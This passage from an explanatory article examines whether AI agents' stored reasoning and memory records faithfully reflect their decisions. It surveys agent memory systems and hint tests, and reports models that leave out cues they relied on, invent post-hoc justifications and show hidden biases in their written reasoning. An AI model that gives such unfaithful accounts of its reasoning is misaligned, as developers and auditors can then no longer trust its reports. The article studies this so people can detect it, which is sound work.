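# Stored reasoning as agent memory: whether the record is faithful, and what it does to later behaviour

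## What does it mean for an agent's stored reasoning to be faithful?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps. It runs commands, calls tools or clicks through web pages, reads the results, and acts again. Many agents save their reasoning and actions from a task, either in full or condensed into a few lessons, and reread some of that text before later decisions. The saved text works like experience for the agent, without any change to the model itself, and gives developers and auditors a written account of why the agent acted as it did. Researchers ask whether such an account is "faithful", but they use the word in three senses, and a record can be faithful in one sense and unfaithful in another.

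### What an agent writes and what it keeps

The language model that drives an agent, called its backbone, takes in a text (the prompt) and continues it. Software runs the model in a loop. At each step, the prompt contains the task, the latest observation (such as a page of search results) and some of the record of earlier steps. The model writes an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt.

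Many agents also write before they act. The text a model produces while working towards an answer or an action is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trajectory is the sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt at a task, though published definitions differ on whether to include the reasoning. *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines a trajectory as a series of observations and actions. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agent reasoning, put a thought before each action. Questions about faithfulness require a definition that includes the reasoning.

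Liu and colleagues split an agent's behaviour at step *t* into two parts:

$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $z_t$ is the new reasoning and $a_t$ is the action. The agent produces reasoning from the history, then an action from both the history and the reasoning. Because the action can depend directly on the history, there is no guarantee that the reasoning determined the action.

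Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text. In these memory systems, the weights stay fixed after training, so finishing a task does not change the model. Each call "begins from scratch" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Apart from what training left in the weights, the model has only its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents differ from other agents, concludes that a model will not recall its earlier commitments or preferences unless someone puts them back into the prompt. An agent that bought a cable on Monday approaches Tuesday's purchase as a fresh copy would, unless the prompt includes some text from Monday.

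Pasting in everything works only for a while, since an agent that runs for days produces more text than any fixed window holds. So the software keeps a memory store, a collection of records outside the weights, and retrieves a few entries when a new task arrives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, write the result as

$$y = \pi_\theta\big([x;\, M^{\text{raw}}(x);\, M^{\text{cond}}(x)]\big)$$

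where $x$ is the new task, the two $M$ terms are the records retrieved for it, and $y$ is the agent's output. The weights $\theta$ are the same before and after; only the text in the brackets differs. A memory store can be quite plain. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature that the AI company offers to developers, is a directory of files that the model creates, reads, edits and deletes, and that persists between sessions. Some systems keep memories inside the model instead, in its weights or internal activations, as Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, describe, but those are much harder to inspect.

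The superscripts in the formula distinguish raw records from condensed ones. A raw record is a trajectory kept as it happened. A condensed record is a summary, lesson or rule that a model wrote from one or more trajectories, and it is usually far shorter. Systems may then rewrite the condensed records into fewer or more general ones, which is called consolidation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a commercial version, a scheduled process that runs between sessions to review past ones and reorganise the memory store. An agent may therefore read a lesson that has been rewritten several times since the original events were recorded.

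Memory can also serve a single task or carry over from one task to the next. Within a task, it may be only the earlier thoughts still in the prompt, the arrangement that *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) examines. Across tasks, the agent reads a record of something already finished. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) treats these as short-term and long-term memory. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that one store can do both jobs, so the difference is in when the agent writes and reads. That difference still affects how easily errors are noticed, because the page a note describes is often still in view during the task but is usually missing when the agent reads the note in a later one.

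### Three links from a decision to a later one

Some process in the model produces a decision, and the model writes reasoning to go with it. A record preserves or condenses that reasoning and enters the prompt when a new decision comes up. "Faithful" can refer to the link between the original decision process and the written reasoning, between the reasoning and the record, or between the record and the new decision.

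**Trace faithfulness** is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the decision. The idea predates language-model agents. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong for some inputs.

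A faithful trace need not describe every computation in the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask for the causally important parts, and break this down into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: the steps matter to the conclusion. If one can replace a step by its negation and get the same answer, the step was idle.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning, and not on an ulterior motive that the reasoning covers up.
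- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. They seem right to grant this, because an agent that made a choice for a foolish reason and wrote that reason down has still given a faithful account of its reasoning.

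*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets much the same requirement, that whatever in the prompt bears on the answer should reach it only through the written reasoning. The gap in Liu and colleagues' formula allows a shortcut around that reasoning, because the action can draw on the history directly. One common failure is what *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls post-hoc reasoning, in which the model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already settled on. An agent's log still shows such reasoning before the action, so the order of the text is not evidence that the model reasoned before it chose the action.

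**Record accuracy** is the degree to which a stored record preserves what the trajectory and its reasoning contained. Luo and colleagues use the phrase "faithful recording" of trajectories in this sense. A raw record should match the original exactly. Condensed records are harder to judge because they are meant to be selective. Hu and colleagues describe writing memories as selecting what may be useful later. *Memory as Belief* (2026) prompts the model that writes the lessons for transferable rules and forbids summaries of the original query. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a prompt for a single imperative rule, without names or values. A lesson should therefore not be faulted merely for leaving things out. The faults that count are additions that the trajectory does not support and the loss of a condition on which the original reasoning depended. *Remembering Is Not Enough* guards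 against one sort of addition by forbidding the model to use a later outcome to invent reasoning that was unavailable at the time. A model that writes a lesson after the event knows the outcome and can easily invent a motive that fits it.

**Reliance on the record** is the degree to which later behaviour depends on what a retrieved record says. Zhao and colleagues call it experience faithfulness and define it causally, so an agent was using a record if changing the record substantially changes the agent's behaviour. According to *The Compliance Trap* (2026), an agent may follow a memory in its prompt, ignore it, or keep repeating it after the situation has changed. A change in behaviour shows that the record mattered, but not that the agent acted on its meaning. For example, if advice to compare prices leads an agent to the most expensive item, its behaviour depends on the advice, but not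 in the intended way.

An outsider can check some of these links more directly than others. Anyone who kept the raw trajectory can compare a lesson with it. To check reliance, one can rerun the later task with a different lesson in the prompt. Trace faithfulness can't be checked as directly, because the decision process that the trace would be compared with is hidden. Researchers use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

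### An invented example: the shopping agent

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the cheapest two-metre HDMI cable. The search page lists five cables with their prices. The agent buys the top one, for £6.50, because of its position. If someone shuffled the list, the agent would buy whatever came first. The top cable is also the cheapest, and before clicking, the agent writes that it compared all five prices and chose the lowest. The user is content, the software logs a success, and the model saves a lesson from the episode to memory, "Compare prices first." Two weeks later, another user wants a charger for a particular laptop, and the software retrieves the lesson.

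The first problem is with trace faithfulness. The agent correctly says that the cable had the lowest price, £6.50, but it misstates why it chose that cable. The price comparison fails Barez and colleagues' test of causal relevance, because the agent would have bought the top cable even if it had cost £12. The trace is also incomplete, because it omits the cable's position in the list, which alone determined the choice. A wrong purchase might have prompted someone to check the trace, but this purchase was right, so the outcome doesn't reveal these faults.

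The lesson's record accuracy is mixed. It keeps the main point of the written reasoning, the comparison of prices, but omits that this user had asked for the lowest price, which was the only reason to compare them. It also adds the word "first", which had no basis in the trace and can suggest that price comes before everything else, including whether the product fits. The lesson also leaves out the list of cables. Someone reading the raw trajectory could have noticed that the agent took the top item, and after ten such trajectories might have suspected a habit, but the three-word lesson gives no sign of this. More careful condensing could have kept the user's request, but it could not have corrected the false reason, which even an exact copy of the trajectory would have preserved.

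In the charger example, the agent may or may not rely on the stored lesson. It might click on the top result again and write that it compared prices, as past experience recommends. The lesson then had no influence on the purchase, although the trace cites it, and if the software stores this trace too, the lesson appears to have worked twice. Or the agent might actually compare prices and buy the cheapest charger on the page, which does not fit the laptop. Here it relies on the record completely, and the purchase goes wrong because a condition was lost when the record was condensed. The agent's written reasoning may look the same in both cases, so one would have to change the lesson, or the order of the results, and see whether the purchase changes.

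In the story as told, several things go wrong together. With small changes, each link fails alone:

| The only link that fails | How the agent chose the cable | What it wrote | Lesson in the store | What it does on a later request for the cheapest cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace faithfulness | Took the top result | "I compared prices and chose the lowest" | "If the user wants the cheapest, compare prices" | Compares prices |
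| Record accuracy | Compared prices | "I compared prices and chose the lowest" | "Choose the top result" | Takes the top result |
| Reliance on the record | Compared prices | "I compared prices and chose the lowest" | "If the user wants the cheapest, compare prices" | Takes the top result |

So evidence about one link is not evidence about the others. An experiment can show that agents follow their notes without testing whether the notes are true. Even if a model's reasoning is honest, a later summary may misrepresent it.

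### Faithful and useful

In the top row of the table, the agent's account of itself was false, but the later agent shopped better because of it. "Compare prices" is good advice for someone who wants the cheapest cable, even though the agent that recorded it hadn't compared them. A true record can also fail to help. Suppose the agent had written, truthfully, that it took the top result without looking at the prices. A later agent might heed that as a warning, or it might ignore the record and get no benefit from it. It might also treat the record as a procedure to copy, in which case all three links hold and the agent still buys whatever is listed first.

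Faithfulness is separate from usefulness, which is whether the agent does its tasks better with the text than without it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that makes the same distinction for explanations in general. A faithful explanation describes how the model decided, which is not the same as giving a correct argument for the answer. To illustrate the point, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

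If an agent completes more tasks after its developers add a memory store, the store is useful, but the higher score alone does not show that the stored lessons are true, that they came from what the agent did, or that the agent acts on their content. Han and colleagues ask whether a memory is merely recalled or causally improves later behaviour. This combines two questions, whether the memory affects behaviour and whether it improves it, since a memory can strongly affect behaviour and make it worse.

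How much an unfaithful record matters depends on who reads it. A user who only wants cheap cables loses little if the reasoning behind the agent's good habit is made up, but a false record can mislead a developer who wants to know why the agent keeps making bad purchases. If the agent has "Compare prices first" in memory and a trace full of price comparisons, the developer will look for a fault in how it handles prices, when the real problem is that it keeps picking the top item.

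## How do agents write, store and retrieve their reasoning?

After the shopping agent made its purchase, software prompted a model to write a lesson and stored the result, "Compare prices first." Most memory systems for agents run the same cycle. The agent acts, something judges the outcome, a model writes a record, and the software stores it. When a similar task arrives, the software retrieves the record and adds it to the prompt. Systems differ mainly in what judges the outcome, how much of the trajectory they keep, and whether stored records can change.

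### One pass through the cycle

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately simple memory system, tested on agents that browse websites and agents that repair software. The store starts empty, tasks arrive one at a time, and the agent never sees the correct answers.

The agent first attempts the task. On the web tasks it alternates between thoughts and actions, a common pattern called ReAct, for at most 30 steps. Then the same backbone, with a different prompt, judges the attempt. It receives the user's request, the trajectory, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply, and it returns "success" or "failure" with reasons. The judge is meant to check that the agent did enough. If the user wanted a shop's most-searched items, for example, the agent should have sorted the items by number of searches before answering. The judge isn't instructed to check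 whether the agent's thoughts were true, so the shopping agent would probably pass because it bought the cable the user wanted.

On the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark built on realistic websites, this judge's verdicts were right only 72.7% of the time, so the model would have written up some failures as strategies that work. To see how much this matters, Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. The agent did best with perfect labels, but its success rate was similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate. This is only partly reassuring, because a real judge's errors are unlikely to be random. It will more often mislabel failed attempts that look successful, and those could teach the agent the same wrong lesson repeatedly.

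The label determines which prompt the model gets for writing the record. After a success, the model analyses why the attempt worked and extracts strategies. After a failure, it looks for the causes and writes lessons for avoiding them. Each trajectory yields at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer content field. The instructions call for items that apply across tasks rather than being tied to particular websites or requests.

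According to a footnote in the paper, web pages are too long to include, so the agent's thinking replaces what it observed. In the cable example, a model working from such a trajectory would read "I compared all five prices" without seeing the five cables. The trajectory would not show that the agent took the top item on the list.

The software saves the request, the original trajectory and the new items together in a file, so an auditor can trace any lesson back to the trajectory it came from. The software appends new items and never merges or deletes old ones. Ouyang and colleagues describe one strategy, for finding information about a particular user, that "evolves" from following navigation links to cross-checking the task's requirements. Since the system only adds items, this development must consist of newer items on the same theme, with the older and cruder ones still in the store.

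When the software retrieves items for a new task, it puts their titles and contents into the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads first. Before each action, the agent must discuss whether to use each item, so the new trace is full of remarks about memory. In one of the paper's examples, the agent explains a step with "According to Memory Item 11". Such remarks are themselves written reasoning, and a later section covers tests of whether stored lessons actually influence what agents do.

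### How the software chooses a record

A store may hold hundreds of records, and the software needs a quick way to find the relevant ones. The usual method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software then compares the vector $q$ of the new task with the vector $r$ of each record, using cosine similarity:

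$$\cos(q, r) = \frac{q \cdot r}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let the laptop-charger request be $(2, 1, 0)$, the old HDMI-cable request $(2, 2, 0)$, and an old request to change a delivery address $(1, 0, 2)$. For the cable, the score is

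$$\frac{2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 2 + 0\cdot 0}{\sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{8}} = \frac{6}{6.32} \approx 0.95$$

and for the address it is $2/(\sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{5}) = 0.4$. The software retrieves the cable record.

ReasoningBank calculates these scores from the users' requests, so the text of a lesson doesn't affect whether it is retrieved. It retrieves "Compare prices first" because both users were buying electronics, although only one wanted the cheapest item. Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are and can't show whether the condition behind a lesson still holds.

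By default, ReasoningBank retrieves the items from one past task. On the 187 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory and 49.7% with one past task. With two, three and four past tasks, the rate fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that extra records introduce conflicts or noise. The drop from one to two is only about seven tasks on one benchmark with one model, so it is weak evidence for an ideal number. It still counts against the idea that retrieving more is always better.

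Other systems search by keyword, follow links in a graph of stored facts, filter by date, or let a language model direct the search, as Han and colleagues describe. An influential early system combined similarity with two other measures. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues ran a simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by a language model and each with a long list of observations. To decide which ones a character should read next, the software calculated

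$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

with each term scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Relevance was cosine similarity. For importance, a language model rated each observation from 1 to 10 when it entered the list, with brushing one's teeth at the low end and a break-up at the high end. Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software had last retrieved the observation, so it stood at about 0.89 after a day and 0.19 after two weeks.

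Suppose a memory of yesterday's breakfast scores 0.89 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.3 for relevance, 1.29 in total. A memory of an argument two weeks ago scores 0.19, 0.9 and 0.8, or 1.89 in total, so the character recalls the argument. Retrieving a memory resets its recency score to the maximum, which makes it more likely to come up again, whether or not it is accurate.

### When a model writes, and who judges

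Other systems write, store and retrieve reasoning differently. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), agents retry a failed task after reading their own account of what went wrong. *ExpeL* (2023) carries lessons over to new tasks. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model repeatedly revises a single text. *Memory as Belief* adds an estimate of how useful each entry is likely to be.

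| System | What the store holds | When a model writes | Who judges the outcome | What the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinn and colleagues | Reflections on attempts at the current task | After a failed attempt | The environment, a fixed rule, a model, or tests that the agent wrote | The last one to three reflections |
| *ExpeL* | Successful trajectories and general rules | After a training phase | The environment | All the rules and some similar trajectories |
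| Suzgun and colleagues | One text of strategies and code | After each answer, or just before it | The model that revises the text | The whole text |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Lessons and the original trajectories | After each task | The backbone | Lessons from the most similar task |
| *Memory as Belief* | Lessons | After several attempts at one task | The environment | Up to three lessons and a fresh synthesis of them |

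Reflexion judged the agent's attempts differently depending on the task. For household chores in a text-based simulation, a simple rule worked well. If the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions, the software stopped it and asked it to reflect. For factual questions, the software compared the agent's answer with the correct one and told the agent only whether they matched. For programming, the agent wrote tests for its own code.

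The reflecting model receives the verdict and the trajectory, and has to work out which action led to the failure and what would have been better. Shinn and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem, because a single "fail" at the end does not identify the step at fault. With these reflections and the simple rule, an agent completed 130 of the 134 household tasks over repeated trials. Each retry repeated the same task, so the agent did not need to search for relevant records, and the last few reflections all went into the prompt.

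ExpeL needed more general lessons, because they had to work on tasks the agent had not yet seen. The agent first practised on a set of training tasks. A model then compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, looked for patterns across the successes, and maintained a list of rules. It could add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down, and a rule was removed when its count reached zero. After some rounds, a rule's wording might come from several trajectories rather than just one.

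Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps no separate entries at all. In its cumulative version, the model answers question $x_i$ with the help of the current text $M_i$, and then a second call to the model, the curator, writes the next version of the text:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The curator has no access to correct answers, so it must judge whether $\tilde{y}_i$ is right, whether anything in it is worth keeping, and which older advice to correct or remove. In a second version, the software first finds the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them. The curator uses these to revise the text before the model answers, so the text can reflect the current question. In the cumulative version, the curator revises the text only after the model has answered.

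Suzgun and colleagues' most striking result came from the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles unaided and 99% with the second version, because early on it wrote a short program that tries all the combinations, and the curator saved it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12% to 14%. A stored program works equally well whether or not the model gave an honest account of how it came to write it. The curator's judgement matters more for advice in words. The curator also has to reproduce everything worth keeping each time it rewrites the text, and a later section describes what gets lost.

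Condensing the history still worked better than pasting all of it into the prompt. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8 (26.7%) with the full history of earlier questions and answers in its prompt, and 15 (50.0%) with the cumulative text. The sample is small, but the full history also takes more compute to read.

### How *Memory as Belief* updates its entries

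In *Memory as Belief*, the wording of an entry stays as the model first wrote it. The system updates its estimate of how likely the entry is to help with a particular task. This estimate takes the form of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with two parameters that act like counts of good and bad results:

$$v \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

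Beta(1, 1) is a flat prior, meaning that all success rates are considered equally likely before an entry is used. If an entry helped the one time it was used, adding that success gives Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67 and a wide spread. If another entry helped 97 times out of 100, the result is Beta(98, 4), with a mean of 0.96 and a narrow spread. Ranking by plain success rate would put the first entry (100%) above the second (97%).

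The system uses a fairly small language model, the estimator, to predict $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the task and the entry together, instead of keeping a tally for each entry. The same advice can therefore get a high value for one task and a low value for another. The paper's example is a method for searching through data that works on small problems but runs out of memory on large ones.

For each new task, the software finds six candidate entries by similarity. It draws a random value from each entry's distribution and combines that value with the similarity score. It then puts at most three entries into the prompt. The random draw, known as Thompson sampling, lets the software occasionally try uncertain entries. A model also writes short guidance that adapts the chosen entries to the task, so the agent reads some advice that was not previously stored.

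After the task, the system has to work out which entry deserves the credit. It reruns the task with one entry left out at a time. Let $R$ be 1 if the agent succeeded with all the entries and 0 otherwise, and let $R_{-i}$ be the result without entry $i$. The entry's contribution is $A_i = R - R_{-i}$, and the value that the estimator should learn to predict is

$$y_i = \lambda\,\frac{1 + A_i}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R + \bar{R}_i}{2}$$

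where $\bar{R}_i$ is the average result over the reruns that kept entry $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the agent succeeds with three entries, fails without the first, and succeeds without either of the others. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first entry gets a target of 1. The second and third each get 0.625, since the agent did well in their company but didn't need them. The system then adjusts the estimator's weights towards these targets. Every entry shares the same estimator, so feedback about one can shift the values of others.

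This procedure is more careful than counting how often an entry was present when the agent succeeded, but it needs one extra run for each entry and an environment that can score every run. A language model can succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical input, so some of the measured contributions will be due to luck. The estimate measures only usefulness, so a lesson based on a false account can still get a high value.

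### A lesson is a new inference

In *Memory as Belief*, the model receives several attempts at the same task, each labelled a success or a failure, and is prompted to write transferable rules, not summaries. It should prefer rules that explain why some attempts worked and others failed, and trust the successful attempts when they conflict with the failed ones. It should also replace one-off names and numbers with general terms. If every attempt failed, it may write only a warning or a check.

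A lesson written following these instructions is an inference about what to do next time, and it may describe reasoning that never took place. Suppose a shopping agent makes three attempts to buy the laptop charger. Twice it buys the cheapest one, which doesn't fit. The third time it picks a different charger for no particular reason, and that one fits. A model comparing the attempts could write, "Check compatibility before price." The advice is sound and the three outcomes support it, but the agent didn't check compatibility in any of them.

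No one asked the model to describe how the agent decided, so misdescribing that decision does not make this lesson unfaithful. The lesson can be judged on whether the trajectories support it and whether it helps. Trace faithfulness still matters for the reasoning inside the trajectories, because the lesson-writing model used that reasoning as evidence. If the reasoning was false, the lesson may be wrong even though the model inferred it competently.

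Some systems don't clearly separate general lessons from reports of why the agent acted. A version of ReasoningBank that makes several attempts at each task also draws lessons from comparing them. But Ouyang and colleagues say their items include "decision rationales" from past experience, which suggests a report of the agent's reasons. Their prompt then presents the items as ones "that I accumulated from past interaction", so the agent receives general advice as a personal memory. Reflexion's notes are also in the first person, although a model writes them by working backwards from a failure. A developer who finds such an item in the store could easily mistake it for the agent's own account of why it acted.

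It helps to link stored reasoning to the evidence behind it. Park and colleagues' characters periodically wrote general conclusions about their recent experience, and each conclusion cited the observations that supported it. ReasoningBank saves the trajectory, which a reader can open. A store that keeps only the latest version of a text, such as the cumulative Dynamic Cheatsheet, provides no way to trace the evidence unless someone has archived the earlier answers.

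### Reasoning within one conversation

Reasoning can also disappear before anyone condenses it into a lesson. Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, and a script called a chat template joins them into a single prompt. Qwen3, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2025, writes its reasoning in a marked section before each reply. By default, its template removes the reasoning from before the user's latest message and keeps only the replies. The agent can therefore read its earlier reasoning while it makes a series of tool calls for one request, but not after the user writes again.

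If the user asks the shopping agent why it chose that cable, the prompt contains the purchase and the reply but none of the reasoning. The model has to infer a reason, much as an outsider would, though its answer may still sound like a recollection. Another agent with the same backbone would still have its reasoning in the prompt if it had written its thoughts as ordinary text, outside the marked section, because the template doesn't remove ordinary text.

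Commercial providers have set different defaults for keeping past reasoning. With its earlier Claude models, Anthropic removed the reasoning of previous turns from the prompt. Starting with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it kept that reasoning by default and let developers clear it. In its 2025 guidance for reasoning models, OpenAI told developers to pass reasoning back between tool calls within a turn. The system discarded that reasoning after the turn ended.

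Developers may not have the full reasoning to store. OpenAI has given them a summary of it, or an encrypted copy that their software can send back but they cannot read. Anthropic's Claude 4 models also returned a summary of longer reasoning. A developer who saves such a summary as a raw record is saving text that has already been condensed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with something shorter when the context window fills up. Anthropic's version produces a written summary, which an auditor can compare with the original messages if someone has kept them. OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward for the model, but outsiders cannot check what it preserved.

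## Does the reasoning an agent writes down reflect how it decided?

A memory system can store only the reasoning that a model has written, so what a record reveals about a decision depends first on how faithfully that reasoning reflects the way the model decided. Researchers can't compare the two directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly. In a hint test, they add a clue to the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a text-alteration test, they change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments use exam questions, which are easier to score than agent tasks.

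### Planting a hint

The hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). The researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer, then repeats the question with a hint, for instance that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete trace would mention it. Chance accounts for a few switches, since models change their answers about 1–5% of the time for unrelated reasons, according to Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*

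Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in these tests, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training made models use hints more often, they still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Traces that left out a hint the model had used also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking trace isn't necessarily a full account.

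Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In 10,276 runs the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 read the traces from these runs and judged that the reasoning depended on the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for the lowest model to 89.9% for the highest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

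The choice of judge also matters within the same study. In a second count, a trace passed if it contained certain phrases, such as a reference to the professor's belief, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
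| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the two counts differ by 43 points. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often found that the argument didn't depend on the professor's view. Presumably the model mentioned the professor and then gave other grounds for the same answer. A reader of such a trace would learn about the hint but not how much it affected the answer.

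The hint about an earlier conversation is the closest to agent memory, and Sonnet mentioned it least often. Chua and Evans found even lower rates when they inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked it to reconsider. Reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families described this answer's influence in 10%, 6% and 0% of cases, compared with 47%, 59% and 68% for the professor's opinion. An agent with a memory store regularly reads what it supposedly chose before. If these results carry over to agents, its past choices are among the influences it is least likely to mention.

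*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this test is too strict because it assumes that a network's computation can be written neatly as a series of steps. This is a good reason not to call a whole trace false for omitting one cue, since the steps it does contain may have affected the decision. But a developer trying to explain a bad purchase may need the omitted cue, such as the cable's position in the list in the shopping example.

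### Thinking text and answer text

Reasoning models produce their thinking and then the answer that the user sees, and a memory system may keep only one of them. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used nearly the same sample, 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched both the thinking and the answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

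| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 32.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither text | 11.8% |

Models differed widely in how often these words appeared in their thinking but not in their answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its answers. Qwen3.5-27B dropped them between thinking and answer in only 19.6% of cases.

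The 55.4% doesn't measure concealment. Many answers were just a letter, so they left out all the reasoning, including any mention of the hint. The word lists also contained common words like "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of thinking.

Individual examples are more worrying. In one, a hint pointed to the claim that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral deposits on a catheter. DeepSeek-R1's thinking gave a medical reason for a different option, but its answer followed the hint and explained that diabetics produce more dilute urine, with fewer minerals to form deposits. Young found no trace of that explanation in the thinking. A model writing lessons from the saved answer alone would have taken the explanation as the reason for the choice.

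So a developer who wants to know why an agent acted should save the thinking text where the provider makes it available. But the thinking is also generated text, as Young points out, and doesn't give direct access to the computation. In 11.8% of cases, neither text contained any of the words.

### Contradictions without a hint

Models might be more faithful on ordinary prompts, which don't contain planted answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for models that contradict themselves on plain questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no 198 times out of 200, and in the printed example it reached that answer by comparing hemispheres. When they reversed the question, it answered no 126 times out of 200, now arguing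 that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible alone, but together they suggest a bias towards "no" that appears in neither trace.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%.

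This is the same Claude model that mentioned only a quarter of the hints in Chen and colleagues' test, but the two results don't conflict. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their question pairs, and in most of them there may have been no bias to report. The low rates in Arcuschin and colleagues' study therefore don't show that a model's written reasoning would mention a bias when there is one.

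Some contradictions might arise because a reworded question leads the model to recall different facts, in which case the written reasoning could still be faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this possibility, though they found signs of the leaning inside the models before any reasoning began. Their method works for agents too, since shuffling the search results would expose the shopping agent's habit without a planted hint.

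### Altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced tests that alter the reasoning itself. In a recent version, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue from there. In a maths problem, the change might replace a 2 with a 7. In a multiple-choice question, the changed step might be a claim that a wrong option is correct.

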